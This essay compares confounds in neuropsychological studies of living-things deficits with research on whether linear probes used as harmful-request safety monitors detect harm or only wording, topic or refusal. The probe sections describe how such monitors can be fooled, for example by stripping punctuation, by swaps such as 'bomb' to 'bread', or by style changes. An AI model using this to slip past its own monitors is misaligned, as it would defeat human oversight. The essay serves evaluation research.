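*Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) described four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. One of them, JBR, was a 23-year-old electronics student. He had almost no memory for recent events, but he spoke fluently and his intelligence scores were average overall.

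The main test used 96 coloured pictures, half of them animals and plants and half objects. JBR and a second patient, SBY, named or described each picture, and later tried to define the same items from their spoken names. Three judges accepted any reasonable evidence that the patient knew the core of the concept, but gave no credit for the general category alone. JBR defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers". He defined a snail as "an insect animal" and answered "don't know" for a parrot. The other two patients, KB and ING, could not speak well enough for this test, so they heard a word and pointed to the matching picture among five from the same category.

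| Task | Patient | Living things | Foods | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify pictures | JBR | 6% | | 90% |
| Define spoken names | JBR | 8% | | 79% |
| Identify pictures | SBY | 0% | | 75% |
| Define spoken names | SBY | 0% | | 52% |
| Identify pictures, second set | JBR | | 20% | 87% |
| Point to one of five (chance is 20%) | JBR | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| Point to one of five | KB | 45% | 55% | 85% |
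| Point to one of five | ING | 80% | 85% | 97% |

JBR also mimed a suitable action for 65% of objects but only 20% of foods. Since pointing and miming require no speech, trouble finding words can't explain the pattern.

Harder test items might have caused the deficits for living things. Warrington and Shallice had balanced the two halves of the main test for word frequency, or how often a word occurs in print. But that is a poor measure of how often people see or handle the thing the word names. In the count they used, "camel" is more than five times as frequent as "wallet".

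The researchers who tested SBY and JBR knew that harder test items could explain the deficits. For SBY, they used line drawings from a set of 260 that Snodgrass and Vanderwart published in 1980, with ratings of how familiar each item is and how intricate its drawing is. SBY identified 60% of the objects, 25% of the foods and 13% of the animals, and the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for familiarity. The researchers did not have rated drawings when they tested JBR. They also pointed out that the patients did poorly on foods, which are among the most familiar things.

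In a wider test, JBR's deficit did not fit the label "living things" neatly. He tried to define 12 common words from each of 26 categories, and the researchers used his success with other words of similar frequency to calculate how many he should get right. He defined no flowers, fruits, trees or vegetables, but he also defined only two musical instruments and one precious stone. He defined ten body parts and six animals, and the score for animals was not significantly below the expected 9.5. This test used animals that readily come to mind as examples, while the picture test had included a flamingo, a lobster and an eel. Familiarity may well explain some of the difference between his results with animals on the two tests.

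### The case for an artefact

An apparent deficit for living things may reflect a mild general weakness, because in the drawings usually used as test items, living things are less familiar than objects, more intricate and more similar to one another.

Funnell and Sheridan (1992) tested this with pictures of more and less familiar examples of both living and nonliving things, matched for word frequency and *name agreement* (how consistently healthy people give a picture the same name). Their patient's apparent deficit for living things disappeared on these pictures. Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) reported the same result in a patient who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, after they matched the items for word frequency, familiarity and visual complexity.

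Gaffan and Heywood (1993), in *A spurious category-specific visual agnosia for living things*, looked for the effect in people and monkeys without brain damage. Healthy people who tried to identify line drawings shown very briefly made more errors with living things. Normal monkeys that learned to tell the same drawings apart for food also made many more errors among the living things. The researchers compared both sets of errors with the answers given to these drawings by patients with *visual agnosia*, who fail to recognise what they see. They concluded that damage to visual representation in general could produce an apparent deficit for living things, because living things look more alike.

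This result is hard to dismiss because monkeys know no words and don't use objects such as wallets, so the drawings themselves must have been harder to tell apart. The experiments show that visual similarity can produce such a pattern, but not that it produced JBR's. He did almost as badly with spoken names, which have no visual appearance, as with pictures. To explain this by visual similarity, one would have to claim that hearing "parrot" makes a person picture a parrot and distinguish it from similar birds. Familiarity avoids this problem because it could affect both pictures and words.

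### The replies

Farah, Meyer and McMullen (1996), in *The living nonliving dissociation is not an artifact*, argued that the matched tests had been too small. They used Funnell and Sheridan's pictures, design and analysis to test two other patients. With one attempt at each picture, as in the original study, they found no effect either. With more attempts at the same pictures, both patients showed highly significant differences between living and nonliving things.

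A small naming test can easily miss a real deficit. Suppose a patient can name 50% of living things and 75% of nonliving things. A standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference less than half the time with 20 pictures of each kind, but more than 90% of the time with 100 independent answers for each kind.

Five attempts at 20 pictures are not 100 independent answers, though. When Warrington and Shallice showed JBR and SBY the same 40 pictures twice, both patients tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. Repetition gives a more precise score for these particular pictures but says little about whether other animals would give the same result. Farah and colleagues did show that the null result was weak evidence. They did not show that Funnell and Sheridan's patient had a deficit for living things after all. (Anyone who tests a feature on thousands of tokens from a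 few dozen prompts has the same problem.)

In 1996, Funnell and de Mornay Davies retested JBR with familiarity controlled. He still did worse on living things than on nonliving things of equally low familiarity, so familiarity doesn't fully explain his deficit. But he showed no category effect for highly familiar items, so "has lost knowledge of living things" is too broad a description. The familiar items may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since there is little room for one between categories when a patient gets nearly everything right.

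Familiarity in these studies is an average rating by healthy people, and a patient's own familiarity with an item may differ from it. Sartori and Job (1988) described a patient known as Michelangelo, who had a deficit for living things. Before his illness he had been active in the World Wildlife Fund and could recognise a great many animals, so animals were very probably familiar to him.

Patients with the opposite pattern, who do better with living things than with objects, are a more general problem for the artefact account. If living things are harder for everyone, a general weakness should never leave someone better at them. Warrington and McCarthy had already reported such a patient, VER, in 1983. VER had trouble understanding the names of objects but not those of foods, animals and plants. Warrington and Shallice took this double dissociation to rule out any explanation based on general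 difficulty.

Opposite deficits in two patients don't rule out item difficulty if the patients took different tests, since one test may have used harder objects. Hillis and Caramazza avoided this problem in 1991 by giving two patients the same items. One, PS, was disproportionately bad at animals, while the other, JJ, was relatively good at animals and bad at most other things. No single ranking of the items by difficulty could produce both results. Each patient may still have been weak on different properties of the items, and JJ also had difficulty with fruit and vegetables, so the deficits didn't divide cleanly between living and nonliving things. The study also had no healthy comparison group, so it is unclear how abnormal each patient's pattern was.

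Låg and colleagues (2006) note that earlier studies found a disadvantage for living things in healthy people, but that in later studies with better matched items, healthy people were often better at naming living things. A patient who names animals better than tools may therefore be showing an exaggerated form of a normal difference. Turnbull and Laws (2000) described a patient, SM, who had a deficit for nonliving things on matched pictures and for living things on unmatched ones.

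Capitani and colleagues (2003) reviewed the published cases and concluded that enough had survived proper controls that the deficits could not all be dismissed. This seems right, and it is compatible with the view of Hughes, Woodcock and Funnell, in *Conceptions of objects across categories*, that many of the reported cases may be artefacts of uncontrolled materials. Some deficits are real, but a particular patient's deficit still has to be demonstrated with particular items. Researchers also disagree about whether the real deficits affect a category or a kind of knowledge.

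### Matching

The simplest remedy is to match living and nonliving items on familiarity, complexity and similar properties. Living things are usually less familiar, so matched tests tend to use common animals and obscure objects. A test that compares dogs and horses with thimbles and anvils may be perfectly balanced, but its result applies to an unusual selection from both categories. Matching on more properties makes the selection more unusual and leaves fewer usable items. Kolinsky and colleagues (2002) matched their items on 17 properties.

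Matched items also need to be equally hard for the people taking the test, which researchers usually check by giving the items to healthy people. But equal scores show very little if healthy people name nearly everything correctly. Suppose they score 98% on both categories, and a patient scores 70% on living things and 85% on nonliving things. If the same healthy people saw the pictures for only a fraction of a second, they might score 75% and 90%. The patient's 15-point gap would then be the normal gap, which the easy test had hidden, and would not show a deficit for living things.

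In *When is category specific in Alzheimer's disease?*, Laws, Gale and colleagues (2005) tested patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people on two sets of pictures. The healthy group scored close to the maximum on the usual drawings. They scored lower on the other set, and equally for living and nonliving things. The near-perfect scores on the usual drawings inflated the number of patients who seemed to have a deficit for living things and hid some patients' deficits for nonliving things. A few patients had a deficit for living things on one set and for nonliving things on the other.

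### Crossing

Testing both living and nonliving things at each level of familiarity can reveal a pattern like JBR's, where category matters only for unfamiliar items. Comparing the averages of two matched sets would obscure that pattern. But this design needs items for every combination of category and familiarity, and very few exist for some combinations.

One way to avoid this problem is to invent the items. Shapiro and Olson (2005), in *Is there Evidence of Specialised Semantic Subsystems from Normal Processing?*, drew imaginary animals and vehicles so that they could vary similarity independently of category. The 16 pictures were split evenly among similar animals, dissimilar animals, similar vehicles and dissimilar vehicles. Healthy people rated the animals and vehicles as equally familiar, and the members of each category as equally similar to one another. They could easily tell the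 animals from the vehicles. Participants learned invented names for the pictures, then judged under time pressure whether a name and a picture matched. Similarity had a strong effect, but living things had no significant advantage.

Shapiro, Lamberts and Olson, in *Measuring the Influence of Similarity on Category-Specific Effects*, then used the same pictures to test whether similarity always makes items harder. Fifteen people learned them in mixed sets of eight, such as similar animals with dissimilar vehicles, and did worse on the similar ones. Another 32 people each learned a single group of four, such as the similar animals alone, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers proposed that people notice the differences between similar things more when they have nothing else to compare them with.

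The difficulty of an item therefore depends partly on what surrounds it, and a rating collected for each picture in advance does not capture this. In Warrington and Shallice's main test, animals and plants alternated with objects, the arrangement that should make similar items hardest. In their pointing test, all five pictures came from one category, and all three patients still did worse on animals and foods. This is some evidence that similarity is not the whole explanation, although the pointing test did not control for familiarity.

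A more basic limitation of invented animals is that people have no prior knowledge of them to lose. Tests using them can therefore show what makes pictures hard to learn and tell apart, but not whether brain damage can destroy knowledge of real animals.

### Regression

Regression keeps all the items and makes the adjustment by calculation. In a typical version, *p* is the probability that the patient names an item correctly, and *living* is 1 for living things and 0 for everything else:

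log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · living + *β*₂ · familiarity + *β*₃ · complexity

The computer finds the values of *β* that best fit the patient's answers. If *β*₁ is clearly below zero, the patient does worse on living things than we would expect from the items' familiarity and complexity. Warrington and Shallice made this general kind of adjustment for SBY.

When familiar animals and unfamiliar objects are rare, the patient's performance on them has to be extrapolated from other items. The equation also assumes that familiarity helps equally in both categories. JBR's retest suggests otherwise. A researcher who fitted the equation to his answers without a term for the interaction between category and familiarity would get a single category effect that was too large for familiar items and too small for unfamiliar ones.

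A problem that is easier to overlook is that imprecise familiarity ratings can leave a false category deficit even after adjustment. For example, a patient with no category deficit might gain 20 percentage points of accuracy for each point of true familiarity. If living things are one point less familiar on average, the patient will score 20 points lower on them. If 30% of the variation in the ratings within each category is random error, a simple linear regression will recover only 70% of the effect of familiarity. It will therefore remove 14 of the 20 points and attribute the other 6 to the category. Collecting more answers from the patient will not correct this error and will make the false deficit more statistically significant. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher adjusts a harm feature's activity for ratings of how alarming each text sounds.

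### Correlates that nobody measured

All three remedies work only on properties that someone has thought to measure. Marques, Raposo and Almeida measured several new ones, including the number of parts an item has, how far outlines overlap, and a combined property called variability of the representation. They used these, along with familiarity and whether the item was living, to predict patients' performance. Only variability of the representation contributed significantly. An analysis that left it out could have attributed its effect to the category.

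The category may still matter. If living things differ from objects in this property by nature, the property may be why damage affects them differently, and adjusting for it would then remove the effect the researcher wanted to explain. The regression can't show whether the property is a confound or a cause of the difference.

Age of acquisition, the age at which people learn a word, is a more familiar omission. Hughes and colleagues cite several studies in which it affected how quickly and accurately people name objects. In *New insights into name category-related effects*, Adorni and Proverbio (2009) matched 50 animal words and 50 plant words on length, frequency, familiarity and imageability, expecting that they could attribute any remaining difference to meaning. Healthy volunteers only had to decide whether each string of letters was a real word. They were more accurate with the animal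 words, and recordings from 12 of the volunteers showed different brain responses to the two categories from about 200 milliseconds. Adorni and Proverbio had not matched the words on age of acquisition, and in the paper's subtitle they ask whether it is a possible factor.

Researchers can control for item difficulty once they recognise the problem. For their study of children's concepts, Hughes and colleagues chose 18 items each from animals, fruit and vegetables, implements, and vehicles. Each category had three items from each of six age bands, ranging from things children know before they are three to things they learn after eleven.

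## Do probes for harmful requests read harm or alarming words?

Probes were first used to find out what information an activation contains. Researchers have since adapted them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. One reason is that a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it takes less compute than having a second language model read the text. A monitor for harmful requests also has to let harmless ones through, and whether it can depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

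### Four meanings of "harmful intent"

The label "harmful intent" on a probe may stand for any of four things:

- the requester's purpose, or what they want to do with the answer
- the harm the answer could do, whoever receives it
- the sensitivity of the topic
- the model's own tendency to refuse

A bad purpose, a sensitive topic and a potentially harmful answer usually occur together, but not always. A nurse who asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal has a good purpose, but a model might well refuse, since the topic is sensitive and the answer could do harm. The model might well help a stalker who asks when a gym closes, because the topic is ordinary and the answer would be harmless in almost anyone else's hands.

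Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, treats the correct verdict on a request as a function of its text, the requester's intent, and the context, such as the requester's role and authorisation. A probe can use intent and context only as far as the model's input expresses them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that training a model to comply or refuse according to the user's intent works badly when the intent is unclear, or when the same information has good and bad uses. So for GPT-5 they based the training on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intent.

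Alarming wording is a fifth property, and nobody who uses the label means it. It is also the easiest of the correlates to measure.

### What the words alone predict

To measure how much of a probe's performance comes from wording, researchers train a second classifier, called the *text-only baseline*, without using the model's activations. They turn each prompt into a list of word counts, usually giving more weight to rare words, and fit the classifier to the same training prompts as the probe. If the probe reaches an AUC of 0.95 on new prompts and the baseline reaches 0.90, they credit the probe with the 0.05 difference.

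A probe that outscores a classifier based on word counts has used other information, but that information could be the topic or the sense of an ambiguous word rather than harm. Equal scores are also inconclusive, since the word detector and the harm detector scored the same in the worked example with 1,000 requests.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example of why a baseline is necessary. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful instructions, and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that used only this difference separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99.

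Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and fitted a direction to 100 prompts of each kind. Its AUC averaged 0.982 across 12 small models. It also separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts, which deliberately contain alarming words, with an average AUC of 0.998. That result doesn't rule out wording as the explanation, because two text-only classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same two sources separated AdvBench from the same XSTest prompts with AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987. AdvBench has its own style, which word counts can pick up, so XSTest controls for alarming words only when its harmless prompts are compared with its own harmful ones.

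### Bombs and bread

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate several collections of harmful prompts from ordinary ones. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Simple classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from collections not used in training.

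The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the harmful prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer for the altered prompts is therefore "benign". (In one passage, the researchers write that a probe that understands harm should score low on these prompts, but that would be true only if "malicious" were still the correct answer.) Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original prompts to between 8.0% and 37.0% on the altered ones. The lowest figure comes from a probe on Gemma 3 4B, which labeled 92% of the altered prompts from one collection malicious.

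Alarming words can't explain these errors, because GPT-4o had been told to remove them. The probes were evidently responding to what remained, such as the phrasing of the instructions. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because probes of this kind also classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as benign, so almost any change of style might have had the same effect.

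Alarming words mattered as well. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But these were the original prompts, which can also be classified by counting words, so the altered prompts would have been a better test.

These probes were trained on datasets in which phrasing predicted the label almost perfectly, so they could fit the data without learning anything else. Training a probe on prompts where the obvious cues are less predictive would be a fairer test of whether it *can* detect harm.

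### Holding alarming words constant

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this by training on both parts of XSTest. The first part has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including homonyms, figurative language and historical events. The second has 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the harmless "How can I kill a Python process?" is matched with the harmful "How can I kill a person?"

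Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The prompts formed eight groups, each containing one or two harmless types and their harmful counterparts. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so no probe was tested on a type it had already seen. Tsatsos trained and tested the text-only classifiers the same way. The best of them, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728, while counting single words gave 0.679.

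In a second test, Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and applied them, without retraining, to prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal by other authors. The test used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that OR-Bench's moderation process classified as safe, and 655 that it classified as toxic.

| Base model | XSTest: probe AUC | Margin over text | OR-Bench: probe AUC | Margin over text | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts flagged |
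|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier in all eight groups, so the probes were clearly picking up more than the words. On OR-Bench, the margin fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

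The same probes flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. They separated OR-Bench's toxic prompts from those instructions with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. A developer whose harmless test prompts were all ordinary ones would therefore have thought these probes nearly perfect.

One likely reason the results differ is that XSTest controls for words but often not for topic. A probe can't distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person by the word "kill" alone, but it could recognise that the first is about computing, without representing harm at all. Recognising the topic helps much less on OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts also touch on sensitive topics. If this explanation is right, the probes trained on XSTest partly learned whether the topic is dangerous.

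The result has other possible explanations. The probes were trained on XSTest, and OR-Bench's prompts have different authors and a different style. The text-only classifier's accuracy also fell, from 0.728 to 0.640, although all four probes lost at least slightly more. OR-Bench's labels also come from a moderation process, whose mistakes would lower every score. Training new probes on OR-Bench would help decide between these explanations. If they still did poorly on held-out OR-Bench prompts, the change of style could not be the main reason.

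Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the base model further. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The difference-in-means direction for harm had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

The mathematics makes this less surprising. Suppose the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with averages *d′* standard deviations apart. Then

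AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations form two equal round clouds, rotating the direction by an angle *θ* multiplies *d′* by cos *θ*. For Llama's reasoning successor, a newly trained probe reached 0.930 and the rotation was 35°, which predicts an AUC of about 0.89 for the old probe. Tsatsos measured 0.897.

A probe that still works after the model is trained further may not be detecting harm, since a probe that detects alarming topics could keep working just as well. On the successor reasoning models, the old probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but harmless prompts.

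### Holding the topic constant

Schwarz went further, using 450 pairs that each match a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one person might want to adapt a malicious program for an attack, and another might want to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all. The main results are for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested on 70 pairs in five models.

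The probes' AUC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary test prompts to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The text-only classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance. Measured against this text-only baseline, the probes detected something beyond wording, even with the topic held roughly constant.

The probes were still poor monitors. At thresholds chosen on the training sources, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Yet the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. This can happen if a request's topic affects its score more than its harmfulness does. Suppose a harmful and a legitimate request about malware score 9 and 8, and a similar pair about fraud scores 7 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also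 flags the legitimate malware request. Other types of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so XSTest did not reveal this failure. Wang and colleagues had reported false alarms on 40% to 80% of the same prompts. The false-alarm rate on XSTest evidently depends heavily on a probe's training data and threshold, so a rate from one study should not be generalized to all probes.

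Better training data may help. Schwarz fitted other directions to about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. In three models, the two best methods reached AUCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs without training on them, but they still flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate requests. The activations contain a good deal of information that the AdvBench probes missed. Schwarz also changed the formatting and the way of combining tokens, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone.

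The pairs were also imperfectly matched, as the pictures in the patient studies were. A word-count classifier that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs reached an AUC of 0.955 on the rest, so the wording of the harmful and legitimate requests must still have differed systematically. A language model rated 93% of the pairs as having the same topic, but only 72% as having a similar form.

### Harmfulness and refusal

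Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm might instead be detecting that the model is about to refuse. To test this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, formed two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests that a model refused and one from harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to, namely harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

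At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions tended to join the cluster that matched their harmfulness. A few formatting tokens follow the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn, and at the last of these, the exceptions tended to join the cluster that matched the model's behaviour instead.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the models with each direction. Either one could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they could not tell the directions apart by refusals alone. They therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

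The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a push towards refusal would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader commenting on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction seems to elicit words associated with refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. But if the direction promotes words like "No", the model would still answer "No" even if its judgement of the request had changed.

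The forum version also reports that harmfulness directions differ across risk categories, while refusal directions vary less. A single direction labelled "harmfulness" may therefore cover some kinds of harm better than others.

Llorente-Saguer found further signs that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. Probes detected harmful prompts almost equally well in versions of the models that no longer refuse, with AUCs within 0.003 of the originals. In four chat models, a direction fitted to activations pooled over the whole prompt lay about 73° from one fitted at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues had found refusal. Both directions still separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUCs above 0.9. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a direction depends on how it is extracted, and that one can't tell from the angle whether the two directions are separate features or two views of the same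 feature.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the question to more model families. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, harmful and harmless requests were five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction measured at a later position (a cosine of 0.16). When both directions were measured at the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977. The paper explains that this agreement is close to a tautology because the two directions were built from overlapping sets of requests at that position. The harmful and harmless requests were paired to look alike, but the paper's examples differ in words that hint at whether a request is harmful, such as "embezzle" and "honestly", so the five-standard-deviation separation should also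 be compared with a text-only baseline.

The models also differed in what refusal depended on. In OLMo-3, refusal seemed to depend on a narrow harm signal, while the model's moral judgements drew on broader moral content. This pattern appeared in 42 pairs of requests, but the interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgement included zero. In Llama 3.1, refusal also drew on the broader content. The evidence was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 and only correlational for GPT-OSS. A label such as "harm signal that triggers refusal" may therefore be accurate for only some models.

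Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the steering test. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed a third of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It reversed 23% of Llama 3.1's judgements at first, but none in a repeat experiment that controlled the steering strength and included a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence from this extension therefore comes from one model.

### The requester's purpose

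None of these experiments isolates purpose. Schwarz comes closest, but its labels describe the action a person asks for, and the paper explicitly excludes unexpressed intent and real authorisation.

The benchmark in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a suitable starting point. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. The versions share their subject, type of task and level of detail, and four human annotators agreed that the topic stayed the same. However, Uppaal and colleagues scored the models' answers, not their activations. The versions also use different words to express their different purposes, so a probe could still tell them apart by wording alone.

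To hold the wording of the request fixed, an experimenter would have to use the same request every time and reveal the purpose elsewhere, for instance in an earlier message. The earlier messages would need balancing too, by crossing purpose, wording and topic. For example, a worried parent and a would-be poisoner can both mention poison before asking how much of a cleaning product is dangerous. If the earlier messages give no clue to the purpose, neither the model nor any probe can tell the two people apart.

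## Does a living-things deficit concern the category or a kind of knowledge?

A probe that outperforms word counts may still be tracking the topic of a request, or the model's readiness to refuse, instead of harm. Neuropsychologists faced a similar ambiguity with patients who still did worse with living things after controls for familiarity and visual complexity. These patients might have lost knowledge of living things as such, or some kind of knowledge that matters more for living things than for tools.

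### Three explanations

Warrington and Shallice favoured the view that the deficit concerns a kind of knowledge. On their *sensory/functional theory*, the brain keeps knowledge of how things look apart from knowledge of what they are for. We distinguish a leopard from similar animals mainly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mainly by its use, so damage to visual knowledge should affect animals more. The theory can also explain JBR's trouble with precious stones, which are not alive but differ mostly in how they look. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) describes a patient with the opposite deficit, who had lost his knowledge of most nonliving things but still knew about bridges and windmills, which people may also know mainly by sight.

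Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, argued that the deficit concerns the category. They proposed that evolution has produced separate brain mechanisms for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, and that damage can affect one and spare the other. Later versions of this *domain-specific account* allow for four domains: animals, plants, other people and tools.

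A third group of theories explains the deficits by *correlated properties*, without assuming separate stores for each category. Most animals have eyes, legs and fur, and these properties support one another in memory because they occur together. An animal has few properties that distinguish it from other animals, such as a camel's hump. Tools share fewer properties, and a larger share of their properties is distinctive. The same damage can therefore affect animals and tools differently. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen built a network in which types of properties had their own locations but categories did not. Both local and widespread damage to the network impaired one category more than another.

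| Explanation | What a patient can lose separately | What the patient no longer knows about those things |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory/functional | Anything that relies on the same kind of knowledge, alive or not | Mainly how living things look, or what objects are for |
| Domain-specific | Animals, plants, people, perhaps tools | Facts of every kind |
| Correlated properties | Groups whose members closely resemble one another | Distinctive properties more than shared ones |

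All three explanations predict patients who name tools better than animals, so finding more such patients can't show which explanation is right. Their other predictions can help show this, especially those about how narrow a deficit can be and which other losses occur with it. Researchers can likewise compare rival labels for a feature, such as "harmful intent" and "dangerous topic", by testing cases where the labels predict different results.

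### A network with no category units

Farah and McClelland wanted to know whether the sensory/functional theory could account for the deficits at all. They first measured how much each category depends on each kind of knowledge. Forty-two students read dictionary definitions of the living and nonliving things from one of Warrington and Shallice's experiments. Half underlined every description of a thing's appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what it does or is for.

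| | Visual descriptions per definition | Functional descriptions per definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

The definitions of objects also contained more visual than functional descriptions, so the idea that we know objects mainly by their function was wrong, at least by this measure. The network needed only the difference between the two ratios. It worked as follows:

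1. *Units.* The network had 24 units for an item's name, 24 for its picture and 80 for its meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, roughly the overall ratio in the definitions. Name and picture units had no direct connections, so naming a picture depended on the meaning units.
2. *Items.* Ten living and ten nonliving things each received a random pattern of +1s and −1s. A living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 and 6.7.
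3. *Processing.* The researchers presented a name or a picture for ten cycles. In each cycle, unit *i* received the input Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼaⱼ*, where *aⱼ* is the activity of unit *j* and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*. Every unit then updated its activity, which always stayed between −1 and +1.
4. *Training.* After each presentation, a learning rule adjusted the connections to bring every unit closer to its correct value. After 100 passes through the items, the network made no errors.
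5. *Damage.* The researchers destroyed a proportion of the visual or the functional units at random and tested the network on all 20 names and all 20 pictures. An answer was correct if it resembled the right pattern more than any of the other 19.

No unit stood for "animal" or "living". The living things also shared no properties such as legs or fur, because the patterns were random. The categories differed only in how many units of each kind their members used.

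| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

With nearly all its visual units gone, the network scored 73% on nonliving things but 5% on living things, the chance level for 20 items. This happened because a living thing had only about two functional units left to link its picture to its name, while a nonliving thing had almost seven. Damaging the functional units had the opposite effect, though a smaller one.

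The network never had a store of knowledge about living things, though anyone who saw only the scores of 5% and 73% might well conclude that it had lost one. Damage to a part that represents something else can cause a deficit that closely follows a category, if that category depends on the part more than other categories do. The results were similar in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

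### Why facts about function disappear too

A well-known problem for the sensory/functional theory was that some patients had also lost nonvisual knowledge of living things. A patient who had lost only visual knowledge should still know that parrots talk and that people keep them as pets, but JBR knew nothing about parrots. A patient described by Silveri and Gainotti identified only 58% of animals from nonvisual clues, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion, although healthy people had rated the clues as easy.

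Farah and McClelland's network reproduced this loss. They destroyed visual units and measured how closely the activity of the intact functional units matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. With 99% of the visual units destroyed, the match was 0.65 for living things and 0.81 for nonliving things.

The functional units had relied on input from the visual ones. For an average living thing, each functional unit is in a pattern with about 16 visual units and one other functional unit, so destroying the visual units removes about 94% of the other units in that pattern. The figure is about 62% for a nonliving thing. The name and picture units still send input, which helps explain why the functional pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

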